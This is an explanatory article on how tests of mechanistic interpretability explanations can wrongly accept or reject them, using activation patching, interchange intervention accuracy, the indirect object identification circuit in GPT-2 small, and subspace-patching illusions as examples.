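# False positives and false negatives in tests of model explanations

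## Circuits, subspaces and features, and the two ways a validation test can err

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its output. Researchers pick a behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and search the network's internal numbers for whatever produces it. The result is an *explanation*, a claim that a named part of the model, or a simpler model of it, accounts for the behaviour. Even a small language model has more than a hundred million parameters, so nobody can confirm such a claim by inspection. Researchers instead run a validation test, usually by altering the named part and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

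A validation test can err by accepting a wrong explanation, which is a false positive, or by rejecting a correct one, which is a false negative. Many researchers hope to use explanations to monitor and control AI systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of doing so. A developer concerned only with that risk can make the tests stricter, but stricter tests usually reject more correct explanations too.

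### Inside a language model

Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the *residual stream* and describes it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which work in parallel, and one *MLP layer* (short for multi-layer perceptron). An attention head moves information between tokens. It reads from the residual stream at earlier tokens, giving more weight to some than to others, and writes the result into the stream at the current token. An MLP layer transforms the vector at each token separately. The heads and the MLP layer add their outputs to the stream, so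 the stream after a layer equals the stream before it plus those outputs. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a *logit*, a raw score, for every token that might come next. The numbers the network computes along the way are its *activations*, which change with every input, while its weights stay fixed after training.

The additive structure makes testing practical because a researcher can remove one head's contribution from the sum, or replace it with another, and then run the later layers on the result.

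### Three kinds of explanation

A *circuit* is a subset of the model's components and connections that supposedly carries out a task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes one that Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model completes the year with a number above 17. In the proposed circuit, attention heads detect the digits of the starting year, and MLP layers near the end of the network raise the logits of later years.

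A *subspace* is a set of directions in a layer's activations that supposedly encodes a variable. In the simplest case it is one direction, and projecting the activations onto it gives the variable's value as a single number. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found such a direction in GPT-2 small that encodes a name's position in a sentence.

A *feature* is a direction or learned unit that stands for one concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, for which researchers found a direction in the residual stream that steers a chat model towards or away from declining a request. They add that the model may also represent refusal elsewhere, and that this direction may not capture all of it. Many candidate features come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few units from a large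 dictionary.

### The running example: indirect object identification

The circuit that researchers have tested most often performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small. It measured success by the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

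One can solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice, and saying the one that is left. Wang and colleagues proposed that attention heads in GPT-2 small carry out roughly these steps.

- *Duplicate token heads* act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. *Induction heads*, with help from *previous token heads*, supply the same information by a less direct route.
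- *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject), four heads in layers 7 and 8, act at the last word. They fetch the signal from the second "John" and pass it on in a form that turns later heads away from "John".
- *Name mover heads*, three heads in layers 9 and 10, also act at the last word. They attend to the earlier names and copy whichever they attend to, and with "John" suppressed that is mostly "Mary".

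The evidence for the name movers is fairly direct. On average, they put 59% of their attention on the right name. A separate check tested what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, and some of them do not fit the procedure. Two *negative name movers* lower the model's confidence in the right answer, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Eight *backup name movers* normally do something else and take over the copying only when the regular name movers are disabled. Even if the account is correct, it is partial because it leaves out the MLP layers. The model could no longer do the task when Wang and colleagues disabled every MLP layer after the first.

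GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use IOI, partly because so much is known about it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made it one of four tasks in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to GPT-2 small to study the sentences it gets wrong.

### Patching and ablation on one sentence

*Activation patching* means running a model on one input while replacing some of its activations with those from a run on another input. It can test, for example, the claim that head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), one of the name movers, carries the answer.

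1. Run the model on the clean sentence, "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle to", and record the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence, "Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a bottle to", where the right answer is "John". Save the output of head 9.9 at the last word.
3. Run the clean sentence again, overwriting the output of head 9.9 at the last word with the saved one. Let the later layers recompute.
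4. Compare the logit difference with the one from step 1. A large fall means that the head was carrying information on which the answer depends.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this direction *noising*, because it puts corrupted activations into a clean run. The reverse, *denoising*, puts clean activations into a corrupted run and looks for the patch that restores the answer "Mary". When the model needs two heads together, denoising one at a time misses both, because restoring only one doesn't bring the answer back. Noising one at a time misses both heads when either is enough alone, since the intact head still produces the answer. An experimenter who runs only one kind of test can therefore wrongly dismiss a head that the model uses.

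The choice of corrupted sentence matters as much, because a patch reveals only what differs between the two runs. Changing the giver from John to Mary, as above, changes both the answer and its position. "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" keeps the answer but moves it, which isolates the effect of position. Using three unrelated names (Alice, Bob, Charlie) removes the repetition, which exposes every component that depends on it.

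*Ablation* removes a component's contribution without aiming at one particular alternative answer. The crudest version sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, possibly because later components rely on the average output as a kind of baseline. They instead replaced a head's output with its mean over sentences that used the same template but contained three unrelated names. This mean keeps what those sentences share, such as the fact that somebody is giving something to somebody, but loses which name occurs twice. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would have kept the information that some name is repeated, which helps with the task.

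To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it. Wang and colleagues left only the circuit's 26 heads and the MLP layers intact, and measured 87% of the full model's logit difference. But when they ablated only the three name movers, the logit difference dropped by just 5%, because the backup heads compensated.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

For an explanation that takes the form of a simpler model with named variables, the usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA ("interchange intervention" is another name for patching):

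IIA = patching experiments in which the model's output matches the explanation's prediction ÷ all patching experiments

Mueller and colleagues illustrate this kind of test with addition. The explanation is that a language model computes 17 + 25 with a "carry the one" variable held in a certain subspace. The experimenter patches the subspace with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If the explanation is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. An answer of 32 counts as a match and anything else as a miss.

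We can do the same with names. Suppose the explanation is that a subspace holds the position of the repeated name, and that the model answers with the name in the other position. The repeated name is second in "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle to" and first in "Bob and Alice went to the store, Bob gave a bottle to". Patching the subspace from the Bob sentence into the Mary sentence should make the model answer "John".

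IIA can detect a mismatch between a network and its explanation that ordinary accuracy misses. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) contains a toy network that gives the correct output on all four of its possible inputs. The explanation has two internal variables, and each is tested on 16 ordered pairs of inputs, for a total of 32 patching experiments. The network's output differs from the explanation's prediction in six of them, so its IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extends the measure to subspaces by rotating the activations to new axes before patching. It argues for a graded score because networks trained on complex tasks will rarely match a simple model perfectly.

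The score depends heavily on the pairs of inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that when the two inputs are identical, IIA is just the ordinary accuracy of the explanation's outputs. When the inputs differ but the variable has the same value in both, the explanation predicts no change, so a subspace that does nothing will pass. If half the pairs are like this, and the explanation correctly predicts the model's unpatched answers, a meaningless subspace scores 50%.

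### The two error rates

A score such as IIA becomes a test once somebody sets a pass mark. There are then four possible outcomes.

| | Test accepts | Test rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation is wrong** | false positive, probability *a* | correct rejection, probability 1 − *a* |
| **Explanation is right** | correct acceptance, probability 1 − *b* | false negative, probability *b* |

In symbols, *a* = P(accept given wrong) and *b* = P(reject given right). Raising the pass mark lowers *a* and raises *b*, unless the test also improves.

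IOI offers a plausible case of each error. The possible false negative concerns the name movers, which do most of the copying in normal operation. A test that required the behaviour to break when they were ablated would have rejected them, because the drop was only 5%. The possible false positive is a second direction that Makelov and colleagues found in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the circuit. Patching it changed the output as though it encoded the position of the names, but they argue that the model does not use it for this purpose and that the patch activated a normally dormant pathway.

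Neither rate is the number that the user of an explanation wants. The user has an explanation that passed and would like to know how likely it is to be right, which depends also on how likely it was beforehand. Bayes' rule connects the two. In terms of odds (right explanations to wrong ones),

posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − *b*) / *a*

*The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) uses this form for medical studies, with *a* as the significance level and *b* as one minus the power. The correspondence holds only when the null hypothesis is that the explanation is wrong, and some tests of circuits start from the opposite assumption. At the customary values of 5% for *a* and 20% for *b*, passing multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 16. A claim that began with odds below 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%, is still more likely false than true after passing.

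Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate explanations are right, so the prior odds are 1 to 9, and we put all 1,000 through a looser and a stricter test.

| | *a* = 5%, *b* = 20% | *a* = 1%, *b* = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Right explanations accepted | 80 | 60 |
| Right explanations lost | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong explanations accepted | 45 | 9 |
| Share of accepted explanations that are wrong | 36% | 13% |

The looser test accepts only one wrong candidate in twenty, but more than a third of what it accepts is wrong because wrong candidates outnumber right ones nine to one. The stricter test reduces that share to 13% but rejects twice as many right explanations. Which test is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Under both tests, rejections are far more reliable than acceptances. About 2% of the candidates rejected by the looser test are right, compared with 4% for the stricter test. Rejections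 are more reliable because few candidates are right to begin with, and the pattern would reverse in a field where most were right.

### What automated search does to the prior

Wang and colleagues built their circuit by hand, tracing it back head by head from the output. Much of this search is now automatic. Conmy and colleagues' program, ACDC, goes through a model's connections one at a time, patches each with its value from a corrupted input, and permanently deletes it if the output hardly changes. On the task with the years, ACDC kept 68 of some 32,000 connections, all of which earlier manual work had also found. It was less reliable on other tasks, and its results varied with the choice of corrupted inputs. Even a search that wrongly kept only one in a hundred irrelevant connections would have returned about 320 of them, nearly five times the size of the circuit.

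The same arithmetic applies to whole explanations. Suppose a program proposes 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000, and the extra 9,000 are all wrong. The looser test still accepts 80 right explanations, but it now accepts 495 wrong ones too, so 86% of the explanations it accepts are wrong. With the stricter test, 62% are wrong. Returning to the original 36% with *b* unchanged would require lowering *a* to less than half a percent.

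This problem arose earlier in genetics. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, imagines a study that checks 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia when about ten are truly linked. With a 5% significance level and 60% power, a variant that just passes has a probability of roughly 12 in 10,000 of being truly linked. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that a claim's probability depends on much more than the test result, but objected that his model allows no study to supply more than modest evidence, which makes the claim in his title partly circular. Their objection also applies here to some extent, since a bare accept or reject doesn't distinguish an explanation that barely passed from one that passed with an IIA of 99%.

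AI agents now propose the hypotheses as well. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on the language model Claude Opus 4.1. In each round, the system proposes three to five hypotheses about what a component does and designs patching experiments to tell them apart. It averaged 4.5 rounds per component and made 6,382 tool calls in all. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents a system that also chooses which features to examine.

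Testing more candidates lowers the prior only if a smaller share of them are right. An agent that used each round's results to discard bad ideas could in principle submit better candidates than a hurried human, but there is little evidence of this so far. Haklay and colleagues compared their agent with a version that received a fixed batch of results and answered in one pass, and the two agreed with published human explanations about equally well. That agreement is hard to interpret because Claude could recite the IOI circuit from memory, including the numbers of individual heads. The published labels may also be wrong. One head in another model was labeled a "previous token head", but on 150 ordinary texts it gave the previous token its highest attention only 42% of the time.

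Search also makes the test less reliable. Mueller and colleagues explain that some methods for finding subspaces train the subspace to maximise the score later used to judge it. Wrong candidates found this way are more likely to pass than wrong candidates that somebody guessed, so *a* goes up even though the test has not changed. Testing on fresh inputs catches some of this, but not a flaw that the score has on every input. Ioannidis models a related effect in medicine as bias, where some fraction of results that should have been negative are reported as positive. If that fraction is 10%, Pauker's version of the formula cuts the multiplier from 16 to under 6, and in the example with 1,000 candidates the wrong share of the accepted explanations rises from 36% to about 61%.

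*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) proposes adapting multiple-testing methods to circuits for cases where researchers screen thousands of neurons. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) showed that replication also raises the share of positive findings that are true. If each of the 1,000 candidates had to pass the looser test twice, with independent errors, 64 right explanations and about two wrong ones would survive, which is more right and fewer wrong than with the single stricter test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly requires that patching a circuit restore the behaviour, that ablation destroy it, that a simpler replacement preserve it, and that the effect carry over to new examples. The gain from repeating a test depends on the errors being independent. Two patching experiments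 on the same sentence templates share the templates' blind spots, so a wrong explanation that passes the first will probably pass the second.

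## What makes an explanation of a model true

A test result is wrong only if it conflicts with some fact. But a sentence such as "this direction encodes the position of the repeated name" can mean at least four different things, and researchers often don't distinguish them.

- A *readability* claim: somebody could work out the concept from the activations in this part of the model.
- An *effect* claim: changing this part changes the output.
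- A *use* claim: the model relies on this part when it runs on normal inputs.
- A *uniqueness* claim: this is the only correct account of the behaviour at this level of detail.

Consider a toy network with three hidden units that takes a number x and outputs it unchanged. Units 1 and 2 both hold x, and unit 3 holds 0 for every input. The output is unit 1 plus unit 3, and unit 2 has no outgoing connections.

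| | x is readable from it | Changing it changes the output | The network uses it on normal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Unit 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Unit 3** | No | Yes | No |

"Unit 2 represents x" is true as a readability claim, because a *probe* (a small model trained to predict a concept from activations) would recover x from the unit perfectly. It is false as an effect claim, because no change to unit 2 reaches the output. Forcing unit 3 to 5 raises the output by 5, but the unit stays at 0 on real inputs, so the network doesn't use it. Whether a test that accepts unit 2 or unit 3 has produced a false positive depends on which claim the experimenter meant.

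Patching with values from real inputs would settle the case of unit 3, because it would only replace a 0 with a 0. Cases involving subspaces are harder to settle. The dispute over the second direction that Makelov and colleagues found is largely about whether evidence that patching a direction has an effect, even with values from real inputs, is also evidence that the model uses that direction.

Each of these experiments examines one explanation at a time, so none of them tests whether that explanation is unique. Testing uniqueness requires searching for competing explanations.

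### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested circuits exhaustively in networks small enough to allow it. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran each of its circuits with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

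They then looked for a logic gate that each unit in a circuit could stand for, and more than one gate can fit. For example, a unit that adds the two inputs gives 0, 1, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if anything above 0 counts as "true", and an AND gate if only 2 does. Both readings fit the activations, but each leads to a different explanation of the later layers. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in all.

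The researchers also started from an algorithm and searched the network for places that matched it. They tried two of the dozens of equivalent formulas for XOR and found 159 placements with an IIA of 100%, including some for each formula.

Other small networks gave similar results. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Under 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

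These counts depend on what one treats as a different explanation. Méloux and colleagues left out relabelling, such as swapping 0 and 1, but they counted the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, so some of the explanations may be near-duplicates. Two different formulas for XOR conflict more seriously, since they imply different intermediate computations in the network. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.

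The results also come from tiny networks and explanations with binary variables, and may not carry over to language models. Networks trained on several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model uses the same weights for far more than four tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

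*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a perfect score also doesn't establish where in the network each variable sits, even though the simple model and the network agree exactly under corresponding interventions.

### Flexible maps and random networks

Experimenters usually rotate a layer's activations before patching a subspace. The rotation is one kind of *alignment map*, an invertible function that re-expresses the activations as new variables. The experimenter patches some of these variables and then converts them all back to activations. The theory behind IIA doesn't require the map to be a rotation, or even linear.

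Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any map will do. They proved that for any algorithm that solves a task, and any network that meets five assumptions, some map gives a perfect match on patches taken from real inputs. The assumptions are these:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Every layer's activations differ for different inputs, so no layer loses information.
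- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

They consider these reasonable for real models, while noting that the ones about lost information and reachable outputs can fail.

If every input produces distinct activations, a flexible enough map can work as a lookup table. It can identify which inputs the patched values came from and convert those values into activations that produce the answer the algorithm predicts. The map, rather than the network, then performs the computation described in the explanation.

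Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in experiments on Pythia, a family of small language models. They tested an explanation of IOI with one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second name. Their most flexible maps, neural networks with eight layers, reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem assumes that the network performs the task, so this result goes beyond the theorem. As a use claim, the explanation was false in all of these random models, but the test accepted it.

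The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training will find it. On another task, comparing pairs of vectors, an algorithm that only copies the first vector stayed at an IIA of around 50% with every map tested. On IOI, maps trained on one set of names scored poorly on sentences with new names, so testing with new names would have exposed the spurious match. Testing on new sentences with familiar names did not expose it.

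The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, since the theorem doesn't apply to them. On the largest Pythia model tested, linear maps came close to a perfect score only late in training, roughly as the model learned the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that the choice of maps should depend on what we want a computational explanation to do. It also notes that researchers knew of no pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, which suggests that allowing only linear maps would have missed little so far.

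Sutter and colleagues are less comfortable with relying on linear maps. They cite evidence that some networks encode concepts non-linearly, in which case a linear test would wrongly reject a correct explanation. They recommend linear maps only where there is reason to think the concept is encoded linearly, and see no principled way to choose a map in other cases. In some of their experiments, even a linear map scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

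*Parasite Features* (2026) found the same trade-off among linear maps. Pure rotations missed meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexible maps. Adding another linear step to the rotation made spurious pathways more likely, including one in which the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Restricting the maps makes the test informative, but it lowers the false positive rate partly by raising the false negative rate.

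### One true mechanism or a useful surrogate

People react to these results differently depending on what they think an explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a realist view. They hold that a trained network contains an "ur-explanation", the computation it actually performs over its learned representations, and argue that there is only one. They distinguish *behavioural* faithfulness, where an explanation matches the model's outputs, from *explanatory* faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. On this view, a false positive is any accepted explanation whose steps differ from the model's.

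Méloux and colleagues discuss an alternative, pragmatic view that treats an explanation as a surrogate for the model. The explanation is good enough if it lets somebody predict or control the model in the ways they care about. On this view, a false positive is an accepted explanation that yields wrong answers to the questions it was meant for. Two explanations with different inner steps can both be correct, much as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different entities but make the same predictions.

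*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment whose results realists and pragmatists can interpret differently. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a simple comparison between tokens. The formula "(A or C) and (B or C)" always gives the same answer, so a pragmatist who only wants to predict the model's output can accept either one. But the experiment found a variable for "A and B" inside the model, which supports the first formula. For a realist, accepting the second formula is therefore a false positive. A pragmatist would agree if the explanation also had to predict what would happen if somebody altered that variable.

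If realism is right and the XOR network has exactly one true mechanism, then at least 45,701 of the 45,702 explanations that passed in Méloux and colleagues' study (the circuit readings plus the placements) are false positives. A realist can answer that the tests are too weak, and that many of the explanations describe the same mechanism in more or less detail. But requiring a closer match to the activations may not be enough to single out one explanation, because the unit that could be an AND gate or an OR gate fits its activations equally well either way.

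The pragmatic view makes errors easier to count, because one can put the questions to any model and see how often the explanation gets them wrong, whereas a realist must already know the true mechanism. But the result depends on the list of questions, and almost any explanation can pass if the list is vague or conveniently chosen. The realist has a better argument about cases nobody has tried, which are often the ones that worry people most. There is some reason to expect an explanation to keep working on new inputs if it matches the model's actual steps, but not if it matched the outputs by luck.

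### Explanations that hold for some inputs

Both views have to allow for explanations that are correct on only some inputs. At one position in layer 7 of their model, Li and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to hold the final answer, but its IIA was only about 78%. They then found that the subspace tracks only C. When "A and B" is false, the answer is C, so the explanation that the subspace holds the answer is correct on those inputs.

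This accounts for the score fairly well. A, B and C are each true half the time, so "A and B" is true a quarter of the time. Suppose we patch C from a second input into the first. If the second input's C is true, which happens half the time, the patched model and the explanation both give "true". If it is false, they agree only when "A and B" has the same value in both inputs, which has probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 10/16. The expected IIA is

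1/2 + 1/2 × 10/16 ≈ 81%,

which is close to what they measured. With a pass mark of 90%, the test would reject an explanation that is exactly right for three quarters of inputs. With a pass mark of 75%, it would accept as a general truth something that is false for the rest.

Li and colleagues' method finds such regions automatically. It links two inputs if patching in either direction gives the predicted result for every variable in the explanation, then looks for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. Finally, it trains a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

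They also applied the method to Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a language model from Google. The prompts contained ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question like "Who filled a cup?". They tested the explanation that the model finds the answer by the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of all pairs were linked, but the failures were concentrated in the middle of the list. The explanation worked well for the first three statements and the last, and a simple rule that selected those positions gave an IIA of 90%. A classifier that used sparse autoencoder features to select the inputs raised this to 98%. A researcher who looked only at the overall score would have rejected an explanation that is largely correct for the ends of the list.

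A high score within a group can also be meaningless. Li and colleagues tested a subspace of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that was supposed to represent the language spoken in a city. Its overall IIA was 14.3%, but it reached about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a subspace with no effect would also pass. Li and colleagues rightly did not count this as a success, and concluded that the subspace separates a few large language groups but does not represent language in general.

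More generally, restricting an explanation after seeing the results is risky, because almost any explanation is true of some set of inputs. The classifier is a partial safeguard, since it has to identify the inputs where the explanation holds before anyone patches them. It helps most when the boundary also makes sense apart from the results, as "the start and end of the list" does.

### Scoring against circuits found by hand

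Nobody knows the true mechanism inside a real language model, so researchers have often compared explanations with the best human account instead. To evaluate their search program, ACDC, Conmy and colleagues took circuits that earlier researchers had traced by hand and checked separately whether each connection in the model, or *edge*, was classified correctly as in or out of the circuit. The true positive rate is the share of the hand-found edges that the program keeps, and the false positive rate is the share of all other edges that it keeps. Both rates measure accuracy on individual edges rather than on whole explanations.

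ACDC has a threshold for how much an edge must matter to be kept. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies gives a curve, and the area under it (the AUC) summarises performance. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5. On IOI, ACDC scored 0.87 when it measured an edge's importance by the effect on the model's whole output distribution, but only 0.59 when it used the logit difference. On the year-completion task, it scored 0.85 with the output distribution and 0.46 with that task's own measure, the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones.

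Conmy and colleagues warn that the circuits found by hand probably include edges that don't belong and leave out important ones. Both kinds of mistake distort the measured rates of false positives and false negatives. Suppose a model has 32,000 edges, of which 1,000 form the true circuit. The human reference also has 1,000 edges, but only 800 of them are right. A program that found exactly the true circuit would be scored as having 200 false positives and 200 false negatives, while one that reproduced every human mistake would get a perfect score.

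The second outcome is a realistic worry, because people and programs both find circuits by patching and may miss the same components. But the comparison can be informative. For instance, it showed that ACDC tends to miss the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) still used manually discovered circuits as its standard when it compared a newer method with ACDC.

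### Networks with a known mechanism

One way around the problem is to build the network from the explanation. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short, readable programs into the weights of a transformer. One program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". In the compiled model, an MLP layer marks each token as "x" or not, and an attention head then averages the marks. The remaining layers do nothing. Every variable has its own directions in the residual stream, so we know where it is.

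Compiled models show how much a method's error rate can depend on its settings. On a Tracr model that reverses a list, ACDC had an AUC of 0.20 when Conmy and colleagues patched in activations from corrupted inputs. When they patched in zeros, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly at any threshold.

These models are unlike trained ones, however. Most of their weights and activations are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 more natural transformers to follow known circuits. All but one of the circuits came from Tracr programs, and the other was a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Their training procedure rewards a model for three things:

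- It gives the right answer on ordinary inputs.
- When the experimenters patch a part that belongs to the circuit, its output changes as the circuit predicts.
- When they patch a part outside the circuit, its output does not change.

An earlier training procedure placed no requirement on parts outside the circuit, so models trained with it could match the intended circuit under patching while those parts also influenced the answer.

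Even when a model is built around a known circuit, the true explanation can be disputed. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with averages, only parts in the circuit mattered, as intended. When they used zeros, parts outside it mattered too. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, though the result also fits the common view that zeroing activations is unreliable. Other explanations might also pass the same tests as the circuit.

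A known circuit does let researchers compare search methods without relying on human reconstructions. On 16 of these models, ACDC clearly beat a method that learns which parts to keep by gradient descent, and was statistically indistinguishable from *edge attribution patching with integrated gradients*, which uses the model's gradients to estimate the effect of each patch without running it. That ranking may not hold in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits of equal size in models with more than 160 million parameters, and found that ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy while those from edge attribution patching kept 2–15%. The two comparisons measure different things, since a circuit can preserve accuracy without containing the right edges.

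Mueller and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained their own model with a known IOI circuit. Patching every edge individually, which measures each edge's effect exactly, produced the circuits that most closely matched GPT-2 small's behaviour on IOI. On the model with the known circuit, the same method had an AUC of 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random scores, while the best method reached 0.81. They suggest two possible reasons for the low score. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and the effect of removing one edge may poorly predict the effect of removing many at once.

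## Subspace patching: the dispute over illusions

Patching a direction can switch on a unit that is always 0 on real inputs, if the direction combines that unit with one that varies but has no effect on the output. Patching values from real inputs into the unit alone cannot do this. The output then changes as the explanation predicts, but through a route that the model never uses on real inputs. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Several researchers who developed subspace patching, including a co-author of one version of Makelov and colleagues' paper, have replied that it is not an illusion.

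### How a patch activates a dormant direction

Suppose we patch from input A into input B. Write act_A and act_B for a component's activations on the two inputs, and let v be a direction of length 1. The projections of the activations onto v are p_A = v · act_A and p_B = v · act_B. Patching along v gives

patched act_B = act_B + (p_A − p_B) v

so the patch adds a multiple of v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. It can change the output only if p_A and p_B differ and later layers respond to movement along v.

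A direction that the model uses has both properties. But v can also get them from two unrelated sources:

- A *disconnected* direction differs between A and B, but nothing later in the model reads it, so setting it to any value leaves the output unchanged.
- A *dormant* direction would change the output if it moved, but it has about the same value on all real inputs.

Patching along either direction alone has almost no effect, but patching along their sum, v = (disconnected + dormant)/√2, can have a large one. The disconnected component makes p_A and p_B differ, and the formula multiplies that difference by all of v, so the patch also shifts the activation along the dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mix is the most effective. If v lies at an angle α to the disconnected direction, the shift along the dormant direction is proportional to cos α × sin α, which peaks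 at 45 degrees.

Their toy network illustrates the effect. It multiplies an input x by w1 = (1, 0, 1) to get the hidden activations (x, 0, x), then weights those by w2 = (0, 2, 1) to get the output 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x. Unit 1 is disconnected, unit 2 is dormant, and unit 3 carries the signal. We can patch from x' = 5 into x = 1 along the sum of units 1 and 2 as follows.

1. The hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) for the input 1 and (5, 0, 5) for the input 5.
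2. With v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the projections are 1/√2 and 5/√2, which differ by 4/√2.
3. Adding 4/√2 times v to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

Patching unit 3 instead gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is again 5. Both patches produce x' for every pair of inputs, so both have an IIA of 100%, and testing on more inputs would not distinguish them. But the patch along v sets unit 2 to 2, a value it never takes on a real input, and leaves unit 3 at its old value of 1.

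### The position signal in GPT-2 small

In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal to avoid either the first name or the second. The signal is one bit of information, so it might fit in one direction. Makelov and colleagues looked for that direction with *distributed alignment search* (DAS), the method introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. DAS starts from an arbitrary direction, patches along it between many pairs of inputs, and compares the outputs with those the explanation predicts. It then adjusts the direction by gradient descent to bring the two closer, keeping the model's weights fixed. For a larger subspace, it adjusts a rotation of the activations in the same way. The search uses only the model's outputs, without any information about what each head does.

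They ran DAS on two sets of activations at the last word: the residual stream after layer 8 and the hidden units of layer 8's MLP. Both lie between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but the MLP contributes almost nothing to the task. The test sentences used a new template with new names, objects and places. Each pair differed only in the order of the names, so a successful patch should make the model answer with the repeated name.

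Their main score is the *fractional logit difference decrease*, or FLDD:

FLDD = 1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before it)

A patch with no effect scores 0%. At 100%, the model gives both names the same probability, and above 100% it gives the repeated name a higher one. A negative score means the patch made the right name more likely relative to the repeated one. The paper also reports the IIA, which here is the share of patches that flip the answer.

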